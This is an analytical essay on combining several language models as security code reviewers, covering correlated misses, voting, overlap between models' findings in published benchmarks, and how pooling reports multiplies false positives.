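Two similar reviewers both miss 25% of the flaws, and 98% of those are in the hard half. A flaw that the first reviewer misses is probably a hard one, so the second has a 62.5% chance of missing it too, compared with 40% for flaws overall. A third reviewer finds 60% of all the flaws alone, but only 31% of those the first two missed. If every flaw were either always found or always missed, a second reviewer would add nothing and the pair would still miss 40%.

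Differences in difficulty also affect majority voting, which improves recall only on flaws that each reviewer is more likely than not to catch. For three reviewers with the same miss rates, a majority vote reduces the misses in the easy half from 10% to about 3% but raises them in the hard half from 70% to 78%. Overall it misses about 41% of the flaws, slightly more than a single reviewer does, even though each reviewer catches more than half of them. Eckhardt and Lee likewise show that an average failure rate below one half doesn't guarantee that voting makes a system more reliable.

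Two runs of one model with the same instructions are probably as similar as two reviewers can be. The runs differ by chance, so the second can find new flaws, but a flaw that is hard for the model to find is hard in both runs.

### Reviewers with different strengths

The last row of the table comes from a more general model. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider versions developed by different methods, so that an input that is hard for one may be easy for another. For reviewers A and B, the shared misses become

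E[mA(x) × mB(x)] = E[mA(x)] × E[mB(x)] + Cov(mA(x), mB(x))

The covariance, Cov, is positive if A and B tend to find the same flaws hard, and negative if A's hard flaws tend to be B's easy ones. If B misses 70% of the flaws in A's easy half and 10% of those in A's hard half, the covariance is −0.09 and the pair misses 7% of the flaws, compared with the 16% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. Multiplying overestimates the pair's miss rate only when the reviewers tend to have opposite strengths.

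Littlewood and colleagues found a real case of this in an experiment on railway signalling software. Some students learned to check the code by reading it, and others to test it by running it. Both groups worked on two simulated programs with eight planted faults each, and the analysis covered 27 checkers and 36 testers. In one program, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another.

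Based on the miss rates for that program, two checkers would miss 25.3% of the faults, two testers 32.9%, and one of each only 17.9%. The mixed pair would miss fewer faults than the 21.7% predicted by multiplying the average miss rates, which assumes independence. On the other program it would miss slightly more than predicted (19.9% against 19.4%), but still fewer than two checkers or two testers.

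The students were novices and the programs were small, so the exact figures don't matter much. But the gain came from combining two different ways of looking for faults. Two language models that both read source code may be more like two checkers than a checker and a tester, even if different companies built them.

A weak second reviewer can help less than a second copy of the first, even if its strengths are different. Suppose B misses every flaw in A's easy half and 65% of those in A's hard half. The covariance is still negative, because B does better on the half where A does worse. But A and B together miss about 28% of the flaws, while two copies of A miss 25%.

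Estimates of how many flaws remain, such as those from the animal-counting method described earlier, also depend on whether the reviewers find the same flaws difficult. If the code has 100 flaws, the two similar reviewers from the example find 60 each, with 45 in common, so the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. Together they have found 75, so only 5 seem to be left, when there are actually 25. Two reviewers with opposite strengths also find 60 each but have only 27 in common, so the estimate is 133, which is too high. The estimate depends on a covariance that can't be calculated from the two lists alone.

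### How alike language models' mistakes are

The theory leaves one thing to measure, which is how much the same things are hard for different language models. Researchers have mostly studied this with test questions, using several measures that are easy to confuse.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, the average pair gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

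Kim and colleagues also looked for what makes models agree on wrong answers. On Helm, two models from the same company did so about 2 percentage points more often than others, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 13.5 points more often. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added about 7 points, a shared base architecture about 8, and higher accuracy only about 5. Choosing models from different developers therefore removes some of the similarity, but choosing the most accurate models can bring it back.

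This measure doesn't show how often two models are wrong at the same time, which the shared-miss formula requires. It also doesn't work for yes-or-no verdicts, because two reviewers who both wrongly call a function safe have given the same wrong answer, so the agreement rate is always 100%.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) measure how similar models' mistakes are with a metric called CAPA. Two models with 95% accuracy agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to every option. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy explains. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

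The closest match to the shared-miss formula is in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open-weight models, from five families and with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters, judge whether claims were true. Their main quantity is false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept. If the models wrongly accept shares p1 and p2 of the false claims, then

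false agreement = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1)) × √(p2(1 − p2))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models are wrong on exactly the same claims. The same formula works for missed flaws. With two reviewers that each miss 40%, it gives 16% + ρ × 24%, so the 25% in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.375, and the 7% to −0.375.

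Gorbett and colleagues measured ρ mainly with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. At those correlations, two reviewers that each miss 40% of flaws would both miss about 25% if they came from the same family and 22% if they came from different families, compared with 16% if their errors were independent. In the study, mixing families reduced false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9% with this probe but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

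Mixing families had a small and inconsistent benefit, mainly because a large part of false agreement comes from the product of the models' individual error rates. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across particular pairs, a far bigger difference than that between the family averages.

Other recent work also suggests that a model's family is a poor guide to which models make similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared judges built on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models. Gemma's errors were more similar to the larger Qwen model's than the two Qwen models' errors were to each other. The gain from replacing the judge with a multi-step checking process was largest (10 points) when their errors were least alike and smallest (3 points) when their errors were most alike, although this comes from only six set-ups.

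Picking models by their measured diversity works modestly better than picking them by name. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of five models chosen for diversity gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under a majority vote, while comparison groups that answered equally many questions gave 15.4. When four of the five models had to agree, there was no clear difference.

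None of these tests involves code. The nearest evidence comes from models that write programs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages and checked whether the solutions failed the same tests, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests, for example, they would share an average of 6 × 6 / 30 = 1.2 failures by chance alone.

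The programs' failures overlapped more than chance would predict, on average by about 2 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.4 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Majority votes of five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when one model wrote all five. The overlap on edge cases is especially worrying for security, because many vulnerabilities are edge cases that a programmer forgot to handle.

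### What agreement between models shows

When a second reviewer reports the same flaw, the flaw is more likely to be real, but the increase is smaller if the reviewers tend to make the same errors. Suppose that 5% of functions are vulnerable, and that each reviewer catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. A function that one reviewer flags then has a 24% chance of being vulnerable. If two reviewers flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 65%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36 on both vulnerable and safe functions, the chance is only 36%, so the second flag adds 12 percentage points instead of 41.

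Agreement that the code is clean is harder to interpret, because the flaws both reviewers missed are mostly the hard ones. It also can't be checked from the verdicts alone. Gorbett and colleagues prove that if nobody knows which claims are true, no amount of agreement between two models can rule out that every claim they agree on is false. They can show that some shared errors exist by asking each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both confidently accept the wrong claim and reject the right one, the test detects nothing.

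Disagreement is more informative, since at least one of the reviewers must be wrong. In the same study, disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors, but the other probe also got the remaining 60% wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions. The best single model was right on 90.5%, and a majority vote on only 84.3%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, so a shared mistake often won the vote. Picking out the right answer takes some way of checking answers other than counting votes.

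Models' misses could be more or less similar in code audits than in these tests. A test question shows every model the problem, while an auditor has to find it in a large codebase, so models that explore different files could have less similar misses than they do on questions. But reviewers often share a harness. In the Conduit scans, pattern matching chose the candidate files before any model read them. If the patterns skip a file that contains a flaw, and no model opens that file while investigating another, then m(x) is 1 for every model and adding more models doesn't help. The correlations measured on questions are therefore a reason to distrust the 16%, but they can't be used to calculate the correct figure.

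## How far different models' findings overlap on real code

Overlap varies widely between studies that run several models on the same real code. In Echo's test of three models, 83% of the possible flaws were on only one model's list. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test of 24 models, the figure was 14%. In a study of 14 models repairing 56 flaws, two of the flaws were repaired by exactly one model. Most of the difference comes from how many models took part and what the researchers counted.

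### Twenty-four models on one codebase

The largest of these tests is the Conduit study by Galea Curmi and Wilde. Conduit is a production gateway, written in TypeScript, that passes requests from applications to AI providers. The study tested 24 configurations, each combining a model with a runner, the program that lets the model open files and run commands. Each configuration scanned the same 150 or so candidate files twice, for a total of 48 scans.

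The 48 scans found 265 confirmed root causes of security vulnerabilities. The best configuration used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found 160 of them (60.4%) in its two runs. Each of 38 root causes (14.3%) was found by only one of the 24 models.

The table shows nine of the configurations. The overlap column gives the Jaccard overlap between a model's two runs.

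| Model | Flaws per run | Flaws in both runs combined | Overlap between runs | False-report rate | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | 160 | 0.51 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 130 | 0.62 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 96 | 130 | 0.48 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 120 | 0.58 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 105 | 0.46 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| Minimax-M3 | 69.5 | 93 | 0.49 | 34.5% | $0.28 |
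| DeepSeek V4 Pro (0813) | 50 | 64 | 0.56 | 5.5% | $0.50 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 46.5 | 63 | 0.48 | 12.8% | $2.90 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21 | 23 | 0.83 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

Across all 24 configurations, false-report rates ranged from 5.5% to 34.5%, and neither a high price nor a long list of flaws guaranteed a low rate. The costs cover scanning and the model's check of its own findings, but exclude matching reports to root causes, independent review and proofs of concept. Including this shared work would raise costs most for the models with the most false reports.

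The overlap between two runs of the same model ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, but both extremes come from weak models that found few flaws. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite found 13 flaws in one run and 10 in the other, with 6 in common, while Gemma found 19 in one run and the same 19 plus 4 more in the other. The other 22 configurations ranged from 0.41 to 0.62.

The models' two-run totals add up to 2,220 finds across 265 flaws, so on average about eight models found each flaw. If every flaw were equally hard and the models worked independently, fewer than one of the 265 would have had only one finder. But 38 did, so the flaws clearly varied a lot in difficulty, from those that were easy for most models to those that took luck or an unusual strength to find.

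The 38 flaws work out to about 1.6 per model, so dropping one model would have lost fewer than two flaws on average. Some of these flaws may have been found through luck rather than a special strength of the model that found them. If every model has a small chance of noticing a hard flaw, a third run of another model might have found it too.

The comparison between 60.4% and 100% is also uneven, because it sets 2 scans by the best model against 48 scans by all the models. More runs of GLM-5.3 would close part of the gap. Later parts of the study suggest that extra scans eventually find little. The first 48 scans found 776 defects (security flaws and ordinary bugs), while another 56 scans by four of the same models, together with a second look at rejected reports, confirmed only 65 more. But all of these scans started from the same candidate files, so the results may be approaching the limit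 of what this harness can find in those files, and flaws elsewhere in Conduit may remain unseen.

The models' findings overlapped less on ordinary bugs than on security flaws. Of the 776 defects, 219 were each found by only one model. Of those, 38 were security flaws and 181 were ordinary bugs, which is 35% of the 511 bugs. The models also differed much more in how many bugs they reported than in how many security flaws. GPT-5.5 found 26 bugs per run, and GLM-5.3 found 191.

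### What the 24-model study can't separate

The study ran its models in different agent software. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, the Claude models in Anthropic's own agent software, Composer and Grok in the code editor Cursor, and GLM-5.3-Flash in OpenCode. The other fifteen models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program. GLM-5.3's lead over Claude Opus 5 could therefore come partly from the difference between mini-SWE-agent and Anthropic's software. Among the fifteen models that shared mini-SWE-agent, the yield still ranged from 11.5 to 121 flaws per scan, so the model (or the provider hosting it) matters a great deal.

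The low overlap between the two runs is not purely random variation for Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.8, because their settings also changed. Opus found 35 flaws with "high" reasoning effort in the first run and 64 with "max" in the second. Qwen ran through a different provider each time, with a different way of calling tools.

All of the main results also come from one codebase, Conduit. It is a web service, where many flaws involve missing permission checks or requests to the wrong server. The study does not show that the same models would lead, or overlap to the same extent, on an operating system kernel written in C.

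### What extra context changed

Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested whether a better harness makes up for a weaker model. They gave four models a bare instruction to look for vulnerabilities, then DeepSec's full prompt, which adds a list of flaw categories and advice on avoiding false alarms. They also tried adding six kinds of context to the full prompt. The main kind used the static analyzer CodeQL to map which functions call each other and where data flows.

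| Model | Bare prompt | Full prompt | Full prompt and CodeQL map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

*(Confirmed security flaws per scan, averaged over two runs.)*

The paper's headline result is the gain from the first column to the last. Weighted by severity, this is 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer and 2% for GPT-5.5, so weaker models gain more. The full prompt accounts for most of these gains. Adding the CodeQL map to the full prompt helped only Gemma, and it reduced GLM-5.1's yield by 41%.

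Even that comparison is shaky. The full-prompt scans came from the main benchmark, and for Composer and GLM-5.1 they cost three to four times as much as the scans with the map, even though the map makes the prompt longer. The models apparently did much more work in the benchmark scans for some reason other than the prompt. Results also varied a lot between runs with the same setting. With the map, GLM-5.1 found 29 flaws in one run and 55 in the other.

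A test on 21 known flaws in C and C++ programs from CyberGym was consistent with the headline result. With the map, each of the four models found one or two more flaws. The researchers told the models which file was vulnerable, so the map can't have helped them decide where to look.

Context also changed which flaws a model found, even when the total stayed about the same. With a call graph, models reported fewer passwords and keys written to log files and more cases where an outsider could make the server send requests to an address of their choice. Two reviewers that use the same model can therefore find different flaws if they get different context.

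### Three models, 121 possible flaws

Echo's test used far fewer reviewers. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 searched the same versions of two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, using the same hunting framework. They raised 446 findings, which a cleanup described by Mitchell reduced to 121 distinct possible flaws. Of these, 100 were each reported by only one model, 20 by two and 1 by all three. Before the cleanup, all three models had agreed on eight findings.

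Mythos had the most validated findings overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol did best on one project, and GLM-5.3 found some validated issues that the other two missed. According to Echo's press release on IT Business Net, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), the hunt cost about $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3.

The result is good advertising for Echo Frontier, one of Echo's security products, which runs several models to hunt for unknown vulnerabilities. Echo has not named the three projects because it is still disclosing the flaws to their maintainers, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test yet.

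More importantly, the counts don't show that the models have different strengths. If three reviewers each had an independent one-in-six chance of finding each of 288 flaws, then on average 100 flaws would be on only one list, 20 on two and 1.3 on all three, which is almost exactly Echo's result. Three copies of a single model would give the same numbers if chance alone decided which flaws each copy found.

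The one-in-six figure is in line with at least one other measurement. *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, from Semgrep, which sells code scanners, reports recall of 13 to 17% for GLM-5.3 and versions of xAI's Grok 4.6, with precision of roughly 70 to 90% for most of the models tested. If each reviewer finds only a small part of the flaws present, we should expect their lists to be short and have little in common.

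The calculation doesn't prove that the three models are interchangeable either. Some flaws are easier to find than others, so three copies of one model would probably overlap more than chance predicts. Echo's models may have overlapped less than copies would because they look for different things. Mistaken findings could also have lowered the overlap, since Echo's list includes possible flaws that nobody confirmed with a proof of concept, and two models are less likely to share a mistaken finding than a real one. A fair test would run one of the models three times and compare the overlap with Echo's result, but neither the press release nor Mitchell's report mentions such a test.

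### How 83% and 14% can both be right

The share of found flaws that only one reviewer reports depends heavily on the number of reviewers. In the example above, three reviewers each have a one-in-six chance of finding any given flaw, and 82% of the flaws they find appear on only one list. With 24 such reviewers, that share drops to about 6%, even though the reviewers are no more alike, because another reviewer has nearly always found the same flaw.

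A percentage of unique findings is therefore hard to interpret without the number of reviewers. The gap between Echo's 83% and Conduit's 14.3% doesn't show that Echo's models were more diverse. If anything, 14.3% is surprisingly high for 24 models with two runs each.

Galea Curmi and Wilde counted confirmed root causes, while Echo counted possible flaws that passed its filter. The Conduit models also shared a list of candidate files, which probably raised their overlap.

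### When the best model changes with the task

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 on Airbnb's own confirmed vulnerabilities. On 40 pull requests, GPT-5.5 found 21 of the flaws, Sonnet found 13 and Opus found 7. On 49 repository searches, Sonnet found 35, GPT-5.5 found 30 and Opus found 18.

The change of leader is uncertain because GPT-5.5's lead over Sonnet on pull requests (p = 0.07) and Sonnet's lead on repositories (p = 0.29) could each be due to chance. After correction for seven comparisons, only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus on pull requests remains significant. Each model also ran only once per case, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each finding, including its own, matched the known flaw.

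The records of what the models did are more persuasive than the scores, because they show how the models missed flaws:

- Sonnet and GPT-5.5 both read code that let callers skip a permission check. Sonnet called it an unconventional way of coding, while GPT-5.5 worked out that anybody could trigger a privileged operation.
- GPT-5.5 read files with a well-known unsafe way of loading YAML data in three separate cases and reported nothing. Sonnet reliably searched for such files and flagged them.
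- Opus opened no files at all in 12 of the 40 pull requests. These were mostly small changes that looked harmless.

The first two are differences in what a model recognizes, so adding a second model can catch issues that one model misses. Opus's misses look more like a problem with the instructions. The pull request prompt told reviewers to prefer missing a theoretical issue over reporting noise, while the repository prompt required a full search. Opus's recall rose from 18% to 37% on the repository task.

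All three models also consistently missed four kinds of flaw: errors in business logic and resource limits, known flaws in outside libraries, exposure of data fields that only insiders know to be sensitive, and flaws involving long chains of data passing through several services. Adding more models of the same sort wouldn't help much with these. A model needs a vulnerability database to identify an unsafe library version, and it can't tell from the code alone which fields the company considers sensitive.

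The security firm SRLabs compared four models on a financial dashboard and a voting application. Nohl's *Beyond Fable* sorts the models' findings into 53 categories of flaw and reports that only two categories appeared in all four models' results. Three of the models reviewed both applications, but Google's small Gemma 4 reviewed only the dashboard, so any category specific to the voting application could not have appeared in all four.

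The order of the models changed here too. GLM-5 and the small Qwen3.6 model tied on the dashboard with 49 findings each, but on the voting application Qwen had 34 and GLM-5 had 19. These are counts of reports, not confirmed flaws, and Nohl warns that an equal count doesn't mean equal ability. The models also got different instructions, with a general assignment for Claude Opus 4.6 and six small tasks with exact file paths for Gemma and Qwen.

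When Nohl split the review into several prompts, Claude's findings on the dashboard rose from 22 to 43, and GLM-5's from 28 to 54. Changing the prompts affected the counts more than switching between the two models did, so some of each model's "unique" findings are probably due to its prompts.

### When models repair the same flaws

The clearest evidence against combining models comes from a patching experiment. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) tested whether 14 models could fix 15 real vulnerabilities in Java programs and 41 artificial variants of them. For each vulnerability, a model saw the vulnerable function and had one attempt. A fix counted if the program compiled and passed tests that had failed because of the vulnerability.

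Together, the 14 models fixed 18 of the 56 vulnerabilities, and only two of those 18 had a fix from exactly one model. The two best models fixed 14 each, so pooling every model's fixes would have added only four to the best one's total. Garg and Degiovanni conclude that combining these models would bring little benefit.

The patching figure of 2 out of 56 is quite close to Conduit's 14.3% when both are calculated the same way. The Conduit percentage leaves out flaws that no model found. Leaving out the 38 vulnerabilities that no model fixed makes the patching figure 2 out of 18, or 11%. The results differ more in how much the best models covered by themselves, which was 78% of what the whole group could do in patching, compared with 60% on Conduit.

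A plausible reason is that the models in the patching study were given the right function and knew it contained a flaw. In an audit, reviewers must also open the right file and notice that something is wrong, which leaves more room for them to differ. When all the models look at the same code, stronger ones may mostly fix the flaws that weaker ones fix, plus a few more.

The models also failed together for reasons unrelated to their differences. Fixing one vulnerability required changing the function and updating a library whose version is set in a separate file. The models never saw that file, and none of them made both changes. The 38 failures are also not all independent cases, because 17 of them are variants of two original vulnerabilities.

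The study is weak evidence about current code reviewers because its models include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are several generations old. Even the best model fixed only a quarter of the vulnerabilities. Still, the study is a useful warning that models that complement each other in finding flaws may not do so in other parts of the job.

### A second model or a second run

Adding a second model also adds a second run, and a second run finds new flaws even if the model is the same. On Conduit, the average configuration found about 70 flaws in one run and 92.5 in both runs together, which is 32% more. To establish that a different model helps, a study has to show that it adds more flaws than a second run of the same model.

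Other reports also show that repeated runs help. PentesterLab (2026), a site that teaches security code review, describes a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Pooling the three runs substantially improved coverage for most of the models. Cloudflare reports that one run of its own auditing tool finds about half of the bugs that several runs find, and that these tend to be the simpler ones. Vercel, the company behind DeepSec, also runs each model three times in its benchmark, *DeepsecBench*, but publishes the median, which shows how well a typical run performs but not what the three runs find together.

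Repeating a model helps only up to a point, though, because its runs tend to find the same flaws. GLM-5.3's two runs found 127 and 115 of the 265 flaws on Conduit. They had 82 flaws in common, compared with about 55 if the runs had been independent. A team that had only these two lists and used the animal-counting method would estimate a total of 127 × 115 / 82 ≈ 178 flaws, although the other models' findings show that there were at least 265.

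Using a different model for the second run finds more flaws than rerunning the first model only if the two models' findings don't overlap too much. A second run of GLM-5.3 adds 39 flaws on average to the 121 from the first. GPT-5.6 Luna finds about 105 flaws per run, so using it for the second run is better only if GLM-5.3's first run found fewer than about 66 of them. The published tables give the overlap between two runs of each model but not between different models, so they don't show which option is better. Galea Curmi and Wilde could answer the question with the same data by releasing the overlap for each pair of models.

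Changing the prompts is another way to get different findings. In Nohl's study, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote prompts for the same Qwen model to review code. With Fable's prompts, Qwen reliably found a set of difficult flaws that Nohl already knew about. With Opus's prompts, it missed some of those but reported more flaws overall, including critical ones it never reported with Fable's. The difference came from the prompts and from ordinary variation between runs.

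How reviewers work together also affects what they find. PentesterLab summarizes an Anthropic experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. Agents that could share tools and divide up the work through a forum found many issues that agents with separate assignments missed, and the two approaches' findings overlapped little. But the agents that communicated also agreed with each other too easily and could repeat one mistake across the whole group, so letting reviewers talk can reduce the variety that makes a group useful.

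Price may matter more than overlap when a team chooses a second scan. Scanning Conduit reportedly cost about $105 with GLM-5.3 and about $12 with GPT-5.6 Luna. After a GLM-5.3 scan, adding a Luna scan would cost roughly a tenth as much as running GLM-5.3 again, so it would need to find fewer new flaws to be worth running.

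## How false positives accumulate when reports are pooled

The price of a second scan does not include the work of checking its findings. Each added reviewer produces its own false positives, and pooling the reports keeps them all. Each also tends to find fewer new flaws than the reviewers before it, so the pool usually becomes less precise as it grows.

### A thousand functions with ten flaws

Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags a safe function with probability f. It leaves the function alone with probability 1 − f, and n reviewers that make their mistakes independently all leave it alone with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm is

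1 − (1 − f)^n

When f is small, this is close to n × f for the first few reviewers, so three reviewers raise almost three times as many false alarms as one.

Now take a program with 1,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, and reviewers that each catch 60% of the flaws and wrongly flag 5% of the safe functions. On average, the merging rules give these results:

| Rule | Real flaws | False alarms | Precision |
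|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 6.0 | 50 | 11% |
| Three, pooled | 9.4 | 141 | 6% |
| Majority of three | 6.5 | 7 | 47% |
| Unanimity of three | 2.2 | 0.1 | 95% |

The first reviewer raises about 8 false alarms for each real flaw it finds. The second and third together add 3.4 flaws and 92 false alarms, or about 27 for each extra flaw. A pool of ten would find nearly all the flaws, but it would also flag 397 safe functions.

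The pool's precision is low mostly because flaws are rare. If 500 of the 1,000 functions were flawed, the same pool of three would report 468 real flaws and 71 false alarms, a precision of 87%. The evenly mixed datasets described earlier therefore make pooling look much better than it would be on real software, such as the 27 C projects, where only about 0.4% of the functions contained a documented flaw. Even with ten flaws per thousand functions, at least half of the pool's findings would be real only if each reviewer wrongly flagged no more than about 0.3% of the safe functions.

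An agent that searches a whole repository writes a list of findings instead of judging every function, but its mistakes add up in the same way. Suppose the code has 100 flaws, and each reviewer reports 60 of them plus 10 false findings. If no two reviewers make the same false report, three of them produce 94 real findings and 30 false ones, and ten produce about 100 of each. Each reviewer's list is 86% correct, but the merged list from ten reviewers is only about 50% correct.

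### How often reviewers flag correct code

A false-alarm rate of 5% is optimistic when a model has to give a verdict on every piece of code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a correct and a buggy program for each of more than 700 small programming tasks and asked whether the code met the written requirement. They call the rejection of correct code a "false negative" because they treat "correct" as the positive answer, but it is a false positive in the sense used here. The table shows how many correct programs each model rejected on HumanEval, one of their three benchmarks.

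| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% |

If the first three models made independent mistakes when giving only a verdict, a pool of them would reject about 60% of the correct programs.

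These models are old, and the tasks test whether code does its job, not whether it is secure. Some of the rejections may also be fair, if a short task description was ambiguous. The finding about prompts will probably hold up longer. On MBPP, another of the benchmarks, asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix made it stricter overall. Its wrong rejections rose from 184 to 451, and the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. Security reviewers normally have to explain their findings, so their instructions may make them stricter too.

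Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 wrong rejections by their stated reason. In 48%, the stated reason was that the program's logic was wrong, often without a testable counterexample. Another 14% were based on a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13% on a nonexistent boundary error, and 12% on a misreading of the task.

A test on security code gave a similar result. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it highlighted a flaw the model had found in the FreeBSD operating system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported that several cheap models could also find the flaw when he gave them the relevant function. A reader then pointed out that one of those models still reported a vulnerability in the fixed version. Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. All 18 runs on the old code found the real flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed code also reported a flaw. The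 false reports were based on the idea that an attacker could get around the new check with a negative length, but the field can't hold a negative number. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

The test covered only one function, so two thirds is not a general false-alarm rate, and Fort suspects that his prompt biased the models towards reporting a problem. But the test does show that a perfect score on vulnerable code means little by itself, since a model that flags everything would also get one.

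### When reviewers raise the same false alarms

The formula assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes, but the FreeBSD test suggests they don't. With the runs taken in the order Fort lists them, a majority vote of the six models would have flagged the fixed function in two of the three rounds and tied in the third.

Fort also gave more than 25 models a harmless Java program that looks like a textbook SQL injection. The program puts the user's input in a list but discards it before building the database query. Every version of GPT-4.1 and every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 got it wrong, while some much smaller models got it right. A panel of those larger models would have unanimously reported a flaw that doesn't exist. Similarly, Echo's three models agreed on eight findings before the cleanup and only one afterwards, so the cleanup apparently removed most of the unanimous findings.

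Some safe code looks dangerous, just as some flaws are hard for every reviewer to find. Suppose that 99 of the 990 safe functions look dangerous, and that each reviewer flags half of those and no other safe functions. Each reviewer still wrongly flags 5% of the safe functions on average. Suppose also that, as in the earlier example, reviewers miss 10% of the easy half of the flaws and 70% of the hard half.

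| Rule | Independent: flaws / false alarms | Shared difficulty: flaws / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 6.0 / 50 | 6.0 / 50 |
| Three, pooled | 9.4 / 141 | 8.3 / 87 |
| Majority of three | 6.5 / 7 | 5.9 / 50 |
| Unanimity of three | 2.2 / 0.1 | 3.8 / 12 |

When reviewers make the same mistakes, the second and third together find 2.3 more flaws instead of 3.4, and add 37 false alarms instead of 92. Majority voting loses more of its benefit, because it now performs about as well as a single reviewer and costs three times as much. The false alarms in this example have a correlation of about 0.47, higher than the averages of 0.26 and 0.36 that researchers measured on true-or-false claims, so results for real reviewers may fall between the two columns.

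### Findings that only one reviewer reports

Voting still looks attractive if the reviewers' mistakes are close to independent. In the first example, about 137 findings come from exactly one of the three reviewers, and only about 3 of those are real. A team that discards all of them avoids a lot of checking and loses only the few real ones.

Findings that only one reviewer reports are more likely to be real when the reviewers raise fewer false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 0.3% of the safe functions instead of 5%, about a quarter of these findings are real. At 0.1%, about half are. Voting is therefore most useful on raw output with many false positives and least useful on a list that someone has already filtered.

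Echo's 121 possible flaws are a list of the second kind. A two-of-three rule would keep 21 of them and discard the other 100. Mitchell doesn't report how many of the 100 later passed testing, but some did, because GLM-5.3 alone found some of the validated issues. On Conduit, even a rule requiring only two of the 24 models to agree would have discarded 38 confirmed flaws.

### Duplicates, false positives and inflated severity

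A long list of reports can waste a team's time in different ways:

- A duplicate describes a flaw that is already on the list. Someone has to notice the match, but the flaw may well be real.
- A false positive describes a flaw that doesn't exist, and someone has to investigate it to find that out.
- A finding with inflated severity describes a real flaw but ranks it too high, so the team may fix it before something worse.

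As a team adds reviewers, duplicate reports accumulate faster if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In the 1,000-function example, three reviewers with independent mistakes write about 167 reports, of which 16 are duplicates. If they find the same functions difficult, they write just as many reports, but 72 are duplicates. Many of the false positives then repeat other false positives, and someone still has to match them up.

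Echo's 446 raw findings included both duplicates and false positives. The cleanup removed 325 of them (73%), but this is not a false-positive rate because Mitchell groups false positives with repeated reports, findings in code that an attacker can't reach, and documented behavior. The overlap counts show that few of the removed findings were duplicates between models. The 121 remaining issues account for 143 reports if each model that found an issue reported it once, so merging the three models' lists removes only 22. The other 303 were repeats by the same model or findings that the cleanup rejected.

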